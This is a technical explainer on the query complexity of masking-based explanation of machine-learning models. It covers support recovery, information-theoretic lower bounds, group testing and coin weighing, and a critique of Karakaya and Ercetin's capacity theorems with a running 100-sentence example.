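# How many masked queries it takes to find the few input features that drive a model's output

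## What a masked query is and what counts as finding the explanation

Masking-based explanation is a way to find which parts of an input led a machine-learning model to a particular output. The explainer, usually a program, hides some parts of the input, runs the model on the rest and records the output. It repeats this with other parts hidden, then infers from the outputs which parts mattered. It treats the model as a black box, meaning that it needs to run the model but doesn't need access to its internal computations. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified 26 existing methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input, including several of the most widely used.

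Each run takes compute, and an input with 100 parts has 2^100 (about 10^30) possible combinations of hidden parts, so nobody can try them all. Explainers therefore run a small sample and assume that only a few parts matter. The sample size needed depends on the number of parts, how many of them matter, which parts are hidden in each run, and how the explanation is calculated from the outputs.

### Features, masks and baselines

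The explainer first divides the input into d *features*, units that it will hide or show whole. In a photograph these may be patches of similar pixels; in a text they may be tokens (words or fragments of words), sentences or paragraphs. A *mask* z is a list of d zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature the explainer shows and a 0 for each feature it hides.

Something usually has to stand in for a hidden feature, since most models cannot accept an input with holes in it. That stand-in is the *baseline*: grey or blurred pixels, an average value from the dataset, a blank. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, write the masked input for run number t in a form equivalent to

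x(t) = x · z + baseline · (1 − z)

where the multiplication runs feature by feature. Where the mask has a 1, the original value survives; where it has a 0, the baseline value replaces it. Given an input (a, b, c) and the mask (1, 0, 1), the model receives a, then the baseline's second entry, then c. A *query* is one run of the model on one masked input, and T is the number of queries.

For text, the formula is only schematic. In *ContextCite*, a method for tracing a language model's answer to the sentences it received, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) delete the hidden sentences and join up the rest, though they note that a placeholder would also work. Deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text. In their example, one sentence gives John's home town, the next gives Charlie's, and a third begins with "He". Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John, so the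 masked text contains a claim that the original did not.

### A running example

Suppose a language model is given a 100-sentence article on the history of a river crossing and asked why the ferry stopped running, and it answers that a new bridge took the ferry's passengers. Five of the sentences, numbers 12, 31, 47, 68 and 90, drive this answer, and the other 95 have no effect on it. The number of features, d, is then 100, and the number that matter, k, is 5.

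These sizes are realistic. The Wikipedia articles that Cohen-Wang and colleagues sampled from Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs them with Google searches, averaged 103.3 sentences. Another of their examples was a question about the weather in Antarctica with 98 sentences of context. Two of those sentences appeared to be mainly responsible for the answer, and 32 queries were enough to fit a model that identified them.

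Here, a query returns the probability p that the model assigns to its original answer, converted to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that 0 means an even chance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the same conversion because probabilities are limited to the range from 0 to 1, which makes them awkward to predict with a sum of weights.

Such a sum is the usual assumption about how the output responds to masking. The *additive model* holds that the output is a constant plus a fixed weight for each feature shown:

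g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

In the running example, let the constant be −5 and the weights be 3 for sentence 12, 2 each for sentences 31 and 47, and 1 each for sentences 68 and 90. With the whole article visible, the log-odds are 4, a probability of 98%. With every sentence hidden, they are −5, or 0.7%. Now suppose two masks each show 50 sentences, and the second shows exactly the ones the first hides.

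| Mask | Driving sentences among the 50 shown | Log-odds of the original answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12, 47, 90 | −5 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 1 | 73% |
| Second | 31, 68 | −5 + 2 + 1 = −2 | 12% |

The explainer has no access to the second column. Its only data are which 50 sentences each query showed and the output each query returned. Under the additive model, these data imply that the first 50 sentences carry 3 more units of weight than the other 50. Finding out which sentences carry that weight requires more masks that split the sentences differently.

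The *support* is the set of features that affect the output under masking, here the five driving sentences. Under the additive model, these are exactly the features with nonzero weight. In real inputs, almost any sentence may change a probability slightly, so deciding which sentences count requires a cut-off. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it alone changed the probability of the model's statement by a factor of at least two.

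### Four different goals

"Finding the explanation" can mean several things, and they do not all take the same number of queries.

*Exact support recovery* means naming all k features of the support and no others. If five sentences drive the output, a list with four of them and one irrelevant sentence is a failure. Karakaya and Ercetin mainly target exact recovery, and they measure how often the estimated set differs from the true one. A hundred sentences contain about 75 million sets of five, so finding the right set means resolving about 26 bits of uncertainty, a quantity called the support entropy.

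A user may accept *most of the support*, say four of the five features. This never takes more queries than exact recovery and may take far fewer, because the features with the smallest weights, sentences 68 and 90 in the example, are the most likely to be missed.

*Estimating every weight to a given error* is a stricter goal. If the permitted error is 0.1, the explainer must estimate all 100 weights to within 0.1, including the 95 that are zero. Karakaya and Ercetin derive a minimum number of queries that grows in proportion to d when any of the weights may be non-zero. Their minimum for naming a small support grows roughly in proportion to k and only logarithmically with d. Sufficiently accurate estimates also reveal the support. In the example, an error below 0.5 is enough because the smallest non-zero weight is 1.

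A *certificate* is a set of features that determines the output regardless of the other features. Suppose the output is now yes or no, depending on whether the original answer remains more likely than not. Sentences 12, 31 and 47 together bring the log-odds to at least 2, and no other sentence can lower them, so these three are a certificate. Sentences 12, 31 and 68 are another. A certificate can therefore be smaller than the support, and there may be several equally good ones. It shows which features were enough to determine the output, but it may not include every feature that matters.

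### When two sentences state the same fact

The goals differ most clearly when the input repeats itself. Suppose sentences A and B state the same fact, and either one is enough for the model to answer correctly. The output is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The fourth column below gives the least-squares additive model with all four masks weighted equally, which has a constant of 0.25 and a weight of 0.5 for each sentence.

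| A | B | Output | Additive model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| shown | hidden | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| hidden | shown | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| shown | shown | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The support is {A, B} because each sentence changes the output when the other is absent, so an explainer that returns only A has found half of it. The weights are 0.5 each. Either sentence alone is a complete certificate. Hiding one sentence at a time from the full text, which is the most obvious procedure, doesn't change the output and so suggests that neither sentence matters.

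This happens in real documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, tested four models on questions about long reports, which often repeat a fact, such as a figure that appears in both a chart and the text. They covered the place that annotators had marked as the source of the answer, and then covered every place that stated the same fact. Of the questions that a model had answered correctly with nothing covered, it still answered between 41% and 56% correctly after the first step but not after the second. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, and the team chose only inputs that contained a copy, so the percentages apply only to documents with such repetition. In a separate sample from one standard benchmark, 19.5% of the questions had such a copy.

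Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on these inputs, using 128 queries per input. Where copies existed, the marked passage scored about a third as much as a comparable passage without copies, and all the copies together scored about as much as one unduplicated passage. The additive model had split the score among the copies, much as it does between A and B. No amount of masking could have shown which copy the model used, because hiding one copy tests whether that copy is necessary, and hiding all of them tests whether the answer depends on the fact.

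### Noise and misfit

If the additive model held exactly and outputs never varied, the explainer would face a puzzle in ordinary algebra. In practice the output of a query has two further ingredients:

output = additive model + misfit + noise

*Noise* is random variation between runs on the same masked input. It can come from randomness built into the model, from rounding in the hardware, or from the sampling a language model uses to pick its words. Yuan and colleagues could not control the sampling settings of one of their models, GPT-6.1 Sol, and its answers switched between right and wrong on 3% of their control questions even though the inputs were identical. An explainer avoids sampling noise if it can read the probability of a fixed answer, as ContextCite does, rather than only the finished text.

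*Misfit* is the part of the model's response that the additive model cannot express, and even a deterministic model can have a lot of it. The last column of the table for A and B is all misfit. Averaging many runs of the same query reduces noise but leaves misfit unchanged, so dealing with misfit requires a different set of masks or a richer model. For A and B, the richer model z_A + z_B − z_A·z_B reproduces all four outputs exactly.

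Karakaya and Ercetin nevertheless treat misfit as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. They describe this as a worst case for how much information a query carries, and it makes the mathematics manageable. But it also discards the pattern in the misfit, and in the case of A and B that pattern is what reveals the duplication.

### An explanation is relative to the way of asking

Three methods that use these masks and outputs recur throughout the literature. LIME fits an additive model with a regression that sets many weights to exactly zero and gives more influence to masks close to the full input. KernelSHAP also fits an additive model, but it weights the masks so that fitting to all of them would give each feature its Shapley value. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is added to the input, taken over all orders in which the features could be added.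 *RISE* (2018) scores each region of an image by the model's average output over the masks that show that region.

These methods can explain the same prediction differently without any of them being wrong. Covert and colleagues trace these differences to three choices: how a method removes features, which aspect of the model's behaviour it examines, and how it condenses the results into a score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Their example is a model that multiplies two numbers, applied to the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the two features share the credit equally. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature receives all the credit, because hiding the first replaces a 1 with a 1 and changes nothing.

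The weights also depend on how the masks are drawn. If each mask shows each sentence independently with probability p, the best-fitting weight for A and for B is 1 − p. This weight is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but falls to 0.1 when p is 0.9, because the other sentence is then nearly always shown, which makes the first superfluous. The choice of features matters as much. If A and B are treated as a single feature, the support has one member with a weight of 1, and the misfit disappears. Counting the queries needed to find "the explanation" therefore requires a fixed set of features, a fixed baseline and a fixed way of drawing masks.

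Even with all of this fixed, the result identifies the inputs that affected the model's output, which may differ from the inputs that support its answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a sentence stating a fact may have no effect on the output if the model already learned that fact in training.

### What counts as cost

The budget T is the number of model runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that a ContextCite explanation with 32 queries takes 32 times as much compute as generating the original answer. The runs can be done in parallel and reused to explain any other statement in the same answer. Hiding each of the 100 sentences in the running example in turn would take 101 queries, including one for the full text. In a noiseless additive model, this finds all five driving sentences, so a better choice of masks would have to find them in fewer than 101 queries.

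The query count excludes the computing time of the recovery method, the calculation that turns masks and outputs into an estimated support. The best possible method in Karakaya and Ercetin's analysis fits a separate regression to every candidate support and keeps the one that matches the outputs most closely. They ran it with 12 features, 2 of which mattered, so there were 66 candidates. The running example has 75 million, so a query budget that suffices for this method may be too small for any method that finishes in reasonable time.

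## The fewest queries that could suffice

If the answers to T queries don't contain enough information to distinguish the true support from the other candidates, no method can identify it reliably, however much computing time it has. The smallest T that avoids this failure is the minimum number of queries for LIME, KernelSHAP and every other method. This minimum depends on how many different values an answer can take, whether the masks ever separate one feature from another, and how noisy the answers are.

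### Counting the possible answers

Suppose each query returns one of at most B values. T queries then produce at most B^T different sequences of answers, and a recovery method attaches one guess to each sequence. To be right about every possible support, it needs at least as many sequences as there are supports, so

T ≥ log₂ C(d, k) / log₂ B

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The numerator is the support entropy, which comes to 26.2 bits for the running example. Yes-or-no answers have B = 2, so the explainer needs at least 27 of them. For five sentences out of 10,000, the entropy is 59.5 bits and the minimum is 60 answers. Doubling the number of features adds only about k bits, one for each member of the support.

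This bound also applies to adaptive querying. An adaptive strategy is a tree in which each answer determines the next mask, and a tree with B branches at each of T levels has at most B^T endpoints. The argument doesn't assume that the model is additive, so the bound holds however the model responds to masking.

With fewer queries than the bound requires, the chance of success falls quickly. If all supports are equally likely, the probability of naming the right one is at most B^T divided by the number of supports. In the running example, this limit is 89% with 26 yes-or-no answers, 45% with 25 and 1.4% with 20.

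Whether an explainer can reach the bound depends on what information the answers give. In *group testing*, a technique for finding a few defective items by testing them in batches, each result shows only whether the batch contains at least one defect. A masked query works this way when any one of k sentences is enough for the model to answer correctly, as with the duplicated facts discussed earlier. *Limits on Support Recovery with Probabilistic Models* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2015) proves that about k log₂(d/k) random tests are necessary and sufficient when k grows no faster than the cube root of d. Adaptive tests need the same number to leading order.

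That result allows a small chance of failure, which tends to zero as d grows. If the explainer fixes the masks in advance and they must work for every support, many more masks are needed. *Efficient Deterministic Quantitative Group Testing for Precise Information Retrieval* (2021) gives a lower bound of order k² log d / log k, for k below the square root of d. Adaptive tests can provide the same guarantee with on the order of k log(d/k) queries, according to *Graph Connectivity and Single Element Recovery via Linear and OR Queries* (2020).

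### Sums and counterfeit coins

The additive model returns a sum, which usually carries more information than a yes or no. In the running example the five weights are 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the visible ones add up to a whole number from 0 to 9. A noise-free query therefore has ten possible answers and provides at most 3.3 bits, which lowers the counting bound to eight queries.

Mathematicians have studied this kind of query as a coin puzzle. Some of n coins are counterfeit and differ from the others by a known weight, and a spring scale shows the total weight of any group. Each weighing reveals how many counterfeits the group contains. Finding the counterfeits is the same problem as using masked queries to find the features with non-zero weights in a noise-free additive model, when those weights are all equal.

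If the five driving sentences all had a weight of 1, a query would have six possible answers and the counting bound would be 11 queries. But the six answers are not equally likely. A mask that shows half the sentences shows two or three of the five driving sentences 64% of the time, and none or all of them only 6% of the time. The average information in an answer is its entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible answers, where p is the probability of each. For this mask the entropy is 2.17 bits, compared with 2.58 if all six answers were equally likely, and no other mask size gives more. A fixed set of masks that always identifies the five sentences must therefore contain at least 13 masks.

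The effect grows with the number of coins. When any of the n coins may be counterfeit, counting gives a minimum of n/log₂(n + 1) weighings, as in *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (2022). The true minimum for weighings fixed in advance is about twice that, 2n/log₂ n. *Finding Weighted Graphs by Combinatorial Search* (2012) credits Erdős and Rényi with the lower bound, in 1963, and credits Cantor and Mills, and Lindström, with the designs that match it. The factor of two arises because the number of counterfeits in a large group nearly always falls within a few multiples of √n of its average, so each answer gives about (log₂ n)/2 bits of information.

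When at most k of n coins are counterfeit, on the order of k log(n/k)/log k weighings, all chosen in advance, are necessary and sufficient to find them. *Efficient Deterministic Quantitative Group Testing for Precise Information Retrieval* also reports this bound. Exact sums therefore reduce the number of weighings by a factor of about log k compared with yes-or-no answers.

The exact minimum can remain unknown even in small cases. *A Simple and Efficient Strategy for the Coin Weighing Problem* (2018) considers adaptive weighings of coins with a total weight of two units. For 128 coins, its counting bound shows that at least nine weighings are needed in the worst case, while a simple strategy needs 13. It was an open question whether any strategy could achieve nine.

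### Features that always appear together

If the model's answers are exact real numbers, each can take infinitely many values, so counting the possible answers gives no lower bound on the number of queries when the weights are unknown and unrestricted. A different lower bound still applies when the explainer fixes the masks in advance.

The T masks form a table with one row per query and one column per feature. The column for sentence 31 records which queries showed it. If sentence 32 has an identical column, every query showed both sentences or neither. Moving the weight of 2 from sentence 31 to sentence 32 would leave every output the same, so no method could tell which of them belongs to the support. Exact recovery therefore requires d different columns. A column of T zeros and ones can take only 2^T forms, so T must be at least log₂ d, which is at least seven queries for 100 features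 and 14 for 10,000.

Seven queries are enough in a favourable case. Each sentence gets a unique seven-digit binary number, and query t shows the sentences whose digit t is 1. If the five non-zero weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the explainer is given these values, each answer reveals which of the five weights were visible. For example, a total of 13 can only be 8 + 4 + 1. Seven queries therefore give all seven digits of each driving sentence's number, which identify the sentence.

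Random masks need more queries, because columns can match by chance. If each mask shows each sentence with probability 0.5, two columns match after T queries with probability 2^−T. The running example has 5 × 95 = 475 pairs of one driving sentence and one irrelevant sentence. On average, 3.7 of these pairs have matching columns after seven queries, and 0.03 after 14.

Adaptive masks can improve on log₂ d, but only a little when the weights are known. Five weights produce at most 2^5 = 32 different totals, so each answer gives at most five bits, and getting the required 26.2 bits still takes at least six queries.

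### Noise and the smallest weight

With noise, an explainer may be unable to tell a total of 12 from a total of 13. Suppose each output has bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ. The relevant quantity is now *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which an answer reduces the uncertainty about something unknown. If the answer varies with the unknown support by a variance of V, it provides at most

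½ log₂(1 + V/σ²) bits

because a Gaussian has the largest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. A random mask with a keep probability of 0.5 makes a feature of weight w contribute w²/4 to V.

*Fano's inequality* converts a shortage of information into a chance of error. If the unknown has H bits of entropy, all its possible values are equally likely, and the answers provide I bits about it, then

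probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/H.

In the running example with σ = 1, the five weights give V = (9 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 4.75, so each query provides at most 1.26 bits. Fano's inequality then shows that reducing the error to zero takes at least 20 queries.

Twenty are still far too few, because the sentences with small weights are much harder to find than this calculation suggests. Suppose the explainer already knows all five weights and where the other four driving sentences are, and only has to locate sentence 90, which has a weight of 1, among 96 candidates. That takes 6.6 bits. After the explainer subtracts the known contributions, each output is either 0 or 1 plus noise. The variance before noise is at most 1/4, so each query provides at most 0.16 bits. With 20 queries, any method errs at least 36% of the time, and this lower bound on the error reaches zero only at 35 queries. The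 bound also holds for adaptive masks, because no choice of mask can raise the variance above 1/4. The original problem is at least as hard, because an explainer given the extra information could always ignore it.

Halving that last weight to 0.5 would raise the bound from 35 queries to 128. When a weight is small compared with the noise, the number of queries needed to find it grows with the inverse square of the weight.

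Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, identified this role of the smallest weight in a report whose journal version appeared in 2009. Let b be the smallest non-zero weight divided by σ. He studied measurements that multiply each feature by a random Gaussian number instead of by 0 or 1. Reliable recovery is impossible if T is below a constant times

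log(d/k) / b²

and, provided T·b² also grows without limit, it is possible if T exceeds a larger constant times the greater of

k log(d/k) and log(d − k) / b².

The two conditions agree in order of magnitude when b² is about 1/k and k is well below d. They can differ elsewhere.

Wainwright proved that recovery is possible by analysing the exhaustive method described earlier, which tries every candidate support. The proof shows why both terms appear. In the running example, about 58 million wrong supports share no sentence with the right one. Each is easy to reject because it misses all the signal, but there are so many that they account for the k log(d/k) term. Only 475 wrong supports differ from the right one by a single sentence, but if that sentence has a small weight, they fit the outputs almost as well as the right one does. These supports account for the term in 1/b².

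This proof is useful for showing how the required number of queries grows, but its constants are too loose for choosing how many queries to run. With the running example's numbers, and Gaussian measurements scaled to give the same variance as the masks, its error bound falls to 5% only at about 4,100 queries.

Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2008), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery*, extended the impossibility result to other random measurements, including those with entries of −1 and +1. A 0/1 mask with a keep probability of 0.5 is a measurement of this type, halved and shifted, so their result applies once b is halved as well. With c = b/2, reliable recovery requires T to exceed each of these:

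- (log₂ C(d, k) − 1) / ½ log₂(1 + k c²(1 − k/d))
- (log₂(d − k + 1) − 1) / ½ log₂(1 + c²(1 − 1/(d − k + 1)))
- k − 1.

The second formula generalizes the sentence-90 argument and gives 35 queries. The first formula assumes all k weights equal the smallest one, which is the hardest case for a method that must handle any weights down to that size. It gives 45 queries for five sentences with weights of at least 1.

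### Explanation as communication

Karakaya and Ercetin apply this kind of reasoning to LIME and KernelSHAP. They treat the unknown explanation as a message, the masks as inputs to a noisy channel, and the model's outputs as the received signal. The *explanation rate* is the support entropy divided by the number of queries, R = log₂ C(d, k)/T, or the number of bits each query must provide. The *capacity* C is the largest mutual information between the full list of weights and a single output, over all ways of drawing the masks.

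Their first theorem is a *strong converse*. If R is greater than C, the probability of error is at least 1 − e^(−AT) for some positive constant A, so it tends to one as T grows. This is stronger than Fano's inequality, which shows only that some error remains. The yes-or-no bound behaves the same way, because each missing answer halves the best possible chance of success.

In their proof, Karakaya and Ercetin argue that one output can provide at most C bits about the message, so T outputs can provide at most TC bits. They then apply Wolfowitz's 1957 theorem that the error probability of any code tends to one when its rate exceeds the channel's capacity.

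This argument gives the formulas behind their two minimum budgets. Let C_max be the most information that any single mask can provide. To name a sparse support, the explainer needs

T > (k / C_max) log₂(d/k)

and to estimate all d weights to a resolution of δ, when each may lie anywhere between −B and B (B is now a limit on the weights), it needs

T > (d / C_max) log₂(B/δ).

Karakaya and Ercetin apply the sparse minimum to LIME and the minimum proportional to d to KernelSHAP. They also use the capacity argument to explain why dividing an image very finely produces poor explanations.

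The minimum number of queries is proportional to d only if C_max stays constant as d grows, and it often doesn't. If the d weights vary independently, each with the same variance as the noise, the mask that shows every feature provides ½ log₂(1 + d) bits. This is 3.3 bits for 100 features and 6.6 for 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in d raises the minimum only fiftyfold. Such a saving can be achieved in coin weighing, where 2n/log₂ n exact weighings identify n coins. The minimum does grow in proportion to d if the total variance of the signal stays fixed.

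Their second theorem states that, with random masks and R less than C, the error of the method that tries every support tends to zero. Each support corresponds to a sequence of T predicted outputs, and the distance between the sequences for two different supports grows in proportion to √T. Noise rarely moves the observed outputs from one sequence to another, so the chance of confusing two given supports falls exponentially with T. Adding these chances over all wrong supports bounds the total error. Karakaya and Ercetin state that the sum vanishes exactly when R is below C, and take the two theorems together as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible explanations.

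### Where the proofs fall short

The strong converse contains a mistake that is easy to repair. The total information about the message M splits into two terms for each query:

information from the choice of mask + information from the output, given the mask.

Karakaya and Ercetin drop the first term from their upper bound because it is never negative. But removing a non-negative term can make the sum smaller, so the remainder may not be an upper bound. The step is valid if the first term is zero, as it is when the masks depend only on chance and earlier answers. Their definition also allows the masks to depend on the unknown message. A strategy could then show exactly the five driving sentences in its first mask, and the receiver could read the support from the mask without looking at the output. A real explainer doesn't know the support in advance, so narrowing the definition to exclude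 such strategies is enough to fix the result.

Adaptive masks cause a subtler problem, because the capacity measures what a query reveals to someone who knows only the initial probabilities, whereas an adaptive explainer chooses later masks using earlier answers. Suppose two of four features matter, with equal weights and no noise. The best first mask shows two features, and its answer carries 1.25 bits on average. If the answer is that one of the two matters, then each pair contains one relevant feature, and a mask showing one feature from each pair carries 1.5 bits. In this example, the average over all first answers is still below 1.25 bits, because the other two possible answers identify both relevant features immediately and leave nothing to learn. Karakaya and Ercetin give no argument that the average stays below the capacity in general. A definition of capacity that is safe for adaptive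 masks would take the maximum over states of knowledge as well as over masks.

The claim that the error tends to one also requires the support to determine the weights, but the simulations use random weights. Suppose one feature matters, its weight is drawn from a standard Gaussian, and σ = 3. The capacity is then 0.076 bits per query. At a rate of 0.1, recovery still succeeds when the weight exceeds about 2.3 in magnitude, which happens about 2% of the time. As T grows, the error therefore settles near 98% rather than 100%.

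The second theorem has a more serious flaw. A list of weights records both which features matter and how much they matter, so the information in an output has two parts:

information about the weights = information about the support + information about the sizes of the weights, given the support.

Karakaya and Ercetin compare the whole left-hand side with the entropy of the support alone. Their test case has 12 features, two of which have standard Gaussian weights, and σ = 0.1. The mask that hides nothing returns the sum of the two weights plus noise. This provides ½ log₂(1 + 2/0.01) = 3.8 bits about the sizes of the weights but none about which features they belong to, because the sum has the same distribution whichever two features matter.

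No other mask does better by their measure, since none gives the output a larger variance. The capacity of this channel is therefore 3.8 bits per query, and the mask that comes closest to achieving it is useless for finding the support. (The definition requires every mask to have some chance of appearing, so the capacity is a limit that mask distributions approach but don't reach.)

Naming two features out of 12 takes 6.0 bits, so two queries give a rate of 3 bits per query, which is below capacity. But two fixed masks allow only four different columns, and giving each of the 12 features its own column takes at least four masks. The theorem concerns large T, so this small case doesn't refute it, but the same obstacle persists as T grows. To keep the rate at 3 bits with k = 2, the number of features must grow as about 1.4 × 2^(1.5T). With 20 queries, that means 1.5 billion features but only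 about a million different columns, so even without noise, the chance of naming the right pair is below one in a million.

T fixed masks can separate at most 2^T features, so the support entropy is at most about kT bits and the rate cannot exceed k. With k = 2, the theorem therefore fails at every rate between 2 and 3.8 bits. Replacing the capacity with the information from coin-flip masks wouldn't fix the theorem, because that information is at least 2.6 bits for large d, which is still above the limit of 2.

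The proof has a gap at its last step. How easily noise can confuse two supports depends on the weights of the features in which they differ, but Karakaya and Ercetin never connect C to this dependence. Wang and colleagues had warned in 2008 that the ordinary channel-coding bound is loose when more than one feature matters, because supports overlap and because total signal power can be large while one weight is tiny.

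A weaker form of the impossibility result still holds. For masks fixed in advance, the answers provide at most TC bits about the support, so by Fano's inequality TC + 1 must still be at least the support entropy times the probability of success. The number of queries must therefore be at least of order k log(d/k) divided by capacity, though the true minimum may be much higher. When d and k stay fixed and T grows, the method that tries every support eventually succeeds, but Karakaya and Ercetin have not shown that it succeeds at every rate below their capacity. Reaching the query benchmark they estimate by simulation, which also counts information about the sizes of the weights, is likewise necessary for recovery but doesn't guarantee it.

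### Thresholds with the weights held fixed

Earlier work in information theory had already found a more suitable measure. Aksoylar, Atia and Saligrama, in *Sparse Signal Processing with Linear and Nonlinear Observations* (2013), applied Shannon's theory of communication to sparse recovery, and Scarlett and Cevher's 2015 analysis belongs to the same line of research. Scarlett and Cevher condition on the weights, so that knowledge of their sizes doesn't count as progress towards the support. They also take the worst case over every part of the support. For each non-empty part A, they suppose that the explainer already knows the rest, and compute

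log₂ C(d − k + |A|, |A|) / (bits per query about which features of A are visible)

where |A| is the number of features in A. The largest of these ratios is the threshold, apart from terms that become negligible as d grows. The table applies the formula to the running example with σ = 1 and a keep probability of 0.5, using the Gaussian upper limit for the information per query.

| Sentences still to find | Possible sets | Bits needed | Bits per query, at most | Queries |
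|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 31, 47, 68, 90 | 75.3 million | 26.2 | 1.26 | 20.7 |
| 31, 47, 68, 90 | 3.8 million | 21.8 | 0.90 | 24.2 |
| 47, 68, 90 | 152,096 | 17.2 | 0.66 | 26.0 |
| 68, 90 | 4,656 | 12.2 | 0.29 | 41.7 |
| 90 | 96 | 6.6 | 0.16 | 40.9 |

The pair of sentences with weights of 1 determines the result, about 42 queries, which is twice the figure for the full support. These figures include only the leading terms, and the omitted terms matter in a problem this small. For instance, accounting for the one bit in Fano's inequality lowers the figure for the pair to 39.

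When the weights are random, Scarlett and Cevher's error probability is roughly the chance of drawing weights whose threshold exceeds T, so it can decline gradually as T grows. It drops sharply in several models whose weights are fixed or come from a short list of values. For the linear model, they prove matching thresholds for Gaussian measurements, so the table gives only lower limits for 0/1 masks, and 42 queries may not be enough. Using their recovery method also requires knowing the statistical model that produced the outputs and comparing all possible supports.

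By the same analysis, the minimum number of queries falls if the explainer's list may contain errors. If up to two of the five sentences may be wrong, the explainer can skip the two weakest. Only the parts with three or more members then matter, and the largest ratio in the table falls from 41.7 to 26.0. In group testing, every relevant item has the same effect, so there are no weak items to skip. Allowing a fifth of the list to be wrong lowers the number of tests that Scarlett and Cevher show to be necessary by only a fifth.

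An explainer needs more measurements if it sees only the sign of the log-odds, which shows whether the original answer remains more likely than not. With heavy noise and a fixed number of relevant features, using the sign alone multiplies the required number of Gaussian measurements by π/2, or about 1.6. The increase can be larger when there is little noise and the number of relevant features grows in proportion to d. The explainer then needs at least order d√(log d) measurements, compared with order d when it sees the full output.

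## How finely to divide the input

The explainer needs a definition of one feature before it runs any queries, and this definition sets d. A photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 50,176 features if the explainer hides each pixel separately, or 49 if it hides the cells of a 7 × 7 grid. The article about the ferry has 100 sentences, but an explainer could also divide it into 20 paragraphs of five sentences or, at 25 tokens per sentence, into 2,500 tokens.

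Explainers for language models often use larger units to save queries. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes grouping tokens into phrases, sentences or paragraphs as one of the main ways to keep the computation for attribution manageable. The method in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) divides prompts into about 15 to 24 sentences and allows up to 1,000 queries per prompt, a limit of more than 40 per sentence.

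A second reason to group pixels is that the information in an image generally lies in relationships between many pixels, so hiding a single pixel is unlikely to change the prediction much (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024, *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*).

### When a finer division adds relevant features

A finer division always raises the support entropy, but how much it does so depends on whether k grows along with d.

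| Division | d | k | Support entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, segments | 60 | 3 | 15 bits |
| Image, pixels, if three matter | 10,000 | 3 | 37 bits |
| Image, pixels, if 5% matter | 10,000 | 500 | about 2,860 bits |
| Article, paragraphs | 20 | 5 | 14 bits |
| Article, sentences | 100 | 5 | 26 bits |
| Article, tokens, if one matters in each driving sentence | 2,500 | 5 | 50 bits |
| Article, tokens, if all matter in each driving sentence | 2,500 | 125 | 711 bits |

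If k stays at 3, dividing the image into 10,000 pixels instead of 60 segments adds only 22 bits of entropy. If the relevant region is a fixed 5% of the image, entropy grows by about 0.29 bits per feature. A fixed share is more realistic for photographs, because a face that fills three of 60 segments also fills about 500 of 10,000 pixels. In text, k may stay small, since an answer can depend on a single name or date in a sentence.

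The figure of 2,860 bits applies when every set of 500 pixels is equally likely, including sets scattered all over the image. But relevant pixels usually lie next to each other. If they are known to form an upright rectangle in a 100 × 100 image, there are only about 25.5 million candidates, and identifying the right one takes 25 bits.

A finer division also weakens the signal. Suppose the region has a total weight of W, shared equally among its k features, and each mask shows each feature with probability 0.5. Each feature then has a weight of W/k, and the variance of the output before noise is W²/(4k). As k grows from 3 to 500, this variance falls by a factor of 167, because nearly every mask shows about half of the region. When noise dominates, the number of queries needed to find one particular feature grows with the inverse square of its weight, as described earlier, so it rises by a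 factor of more than 27,000.

Karakaya and Ercetin define a *critical resolution*, the largest number of features d at which the support entropy is no more than the number of queries times the capacity. Their strong converse shows that reliable recovery is impossible above it. They treat k, the number of features that matter, as fixed and the information from T queries as roughly constant in d. But with k = 3, 300 queries and a capacity of one bit per query, the critical resolution is about 10^30 features, far more than any image has. If instead 5% of the features matter, so that k grows with d, it is about 1,060. So for a fixed small support, their formula gives almost no reason to avoid fine divisions. The reason to avoid them is that k grows and the weights shrink as the input is divided more finely.

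They also suggest that the limit applies to text. They argue that if a tokenizer splits a prompt into too many pieces, TokenSHAP, a method that scores individual tokens, may be unable to recover a faithful explanation, because there are more token subsets than a fixed budget can explore. They leave this conjecture for future work to test. However, the number of subsets doesn't determine how many queries are needed. ContextCite needed only 32 in the Antarctica example, which had about 10^29 subsets of sentences. An explainer can also group tokens into larger features, whatever tokenizer the model uses.

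### The Astronaut experiment

Karakaya and Ercetin tested the effect of resolution using "Astronaut", a standard test photograph, with a rectangle around the face as the relevant region. They divided the image into d segments with SLIC, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour. Instead of a trained network, they queried a synthetic function that summed the pixel intensities inside the rectangle and added Gaussian noise. They fitted a linear model to the masks and outputs, and compared its weights with the true importance of each segment, defined as the average importance of its pixels.

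With 300 queries, the estimate correlated strongly with the truth while d was well below 150. The correlation dropped quickly as d approached and passed two reference lines at about 150 (T/2) and 300 (T), and eventually fell towards zero. In an illustration with 800 queries, the heatmap for about 60 segments showed the face, but the one for about 10,000 separate pixels did not. Karakaya and Ercetin conclude that the finer explanations exceed the channel's capacity, so no method could recover them.

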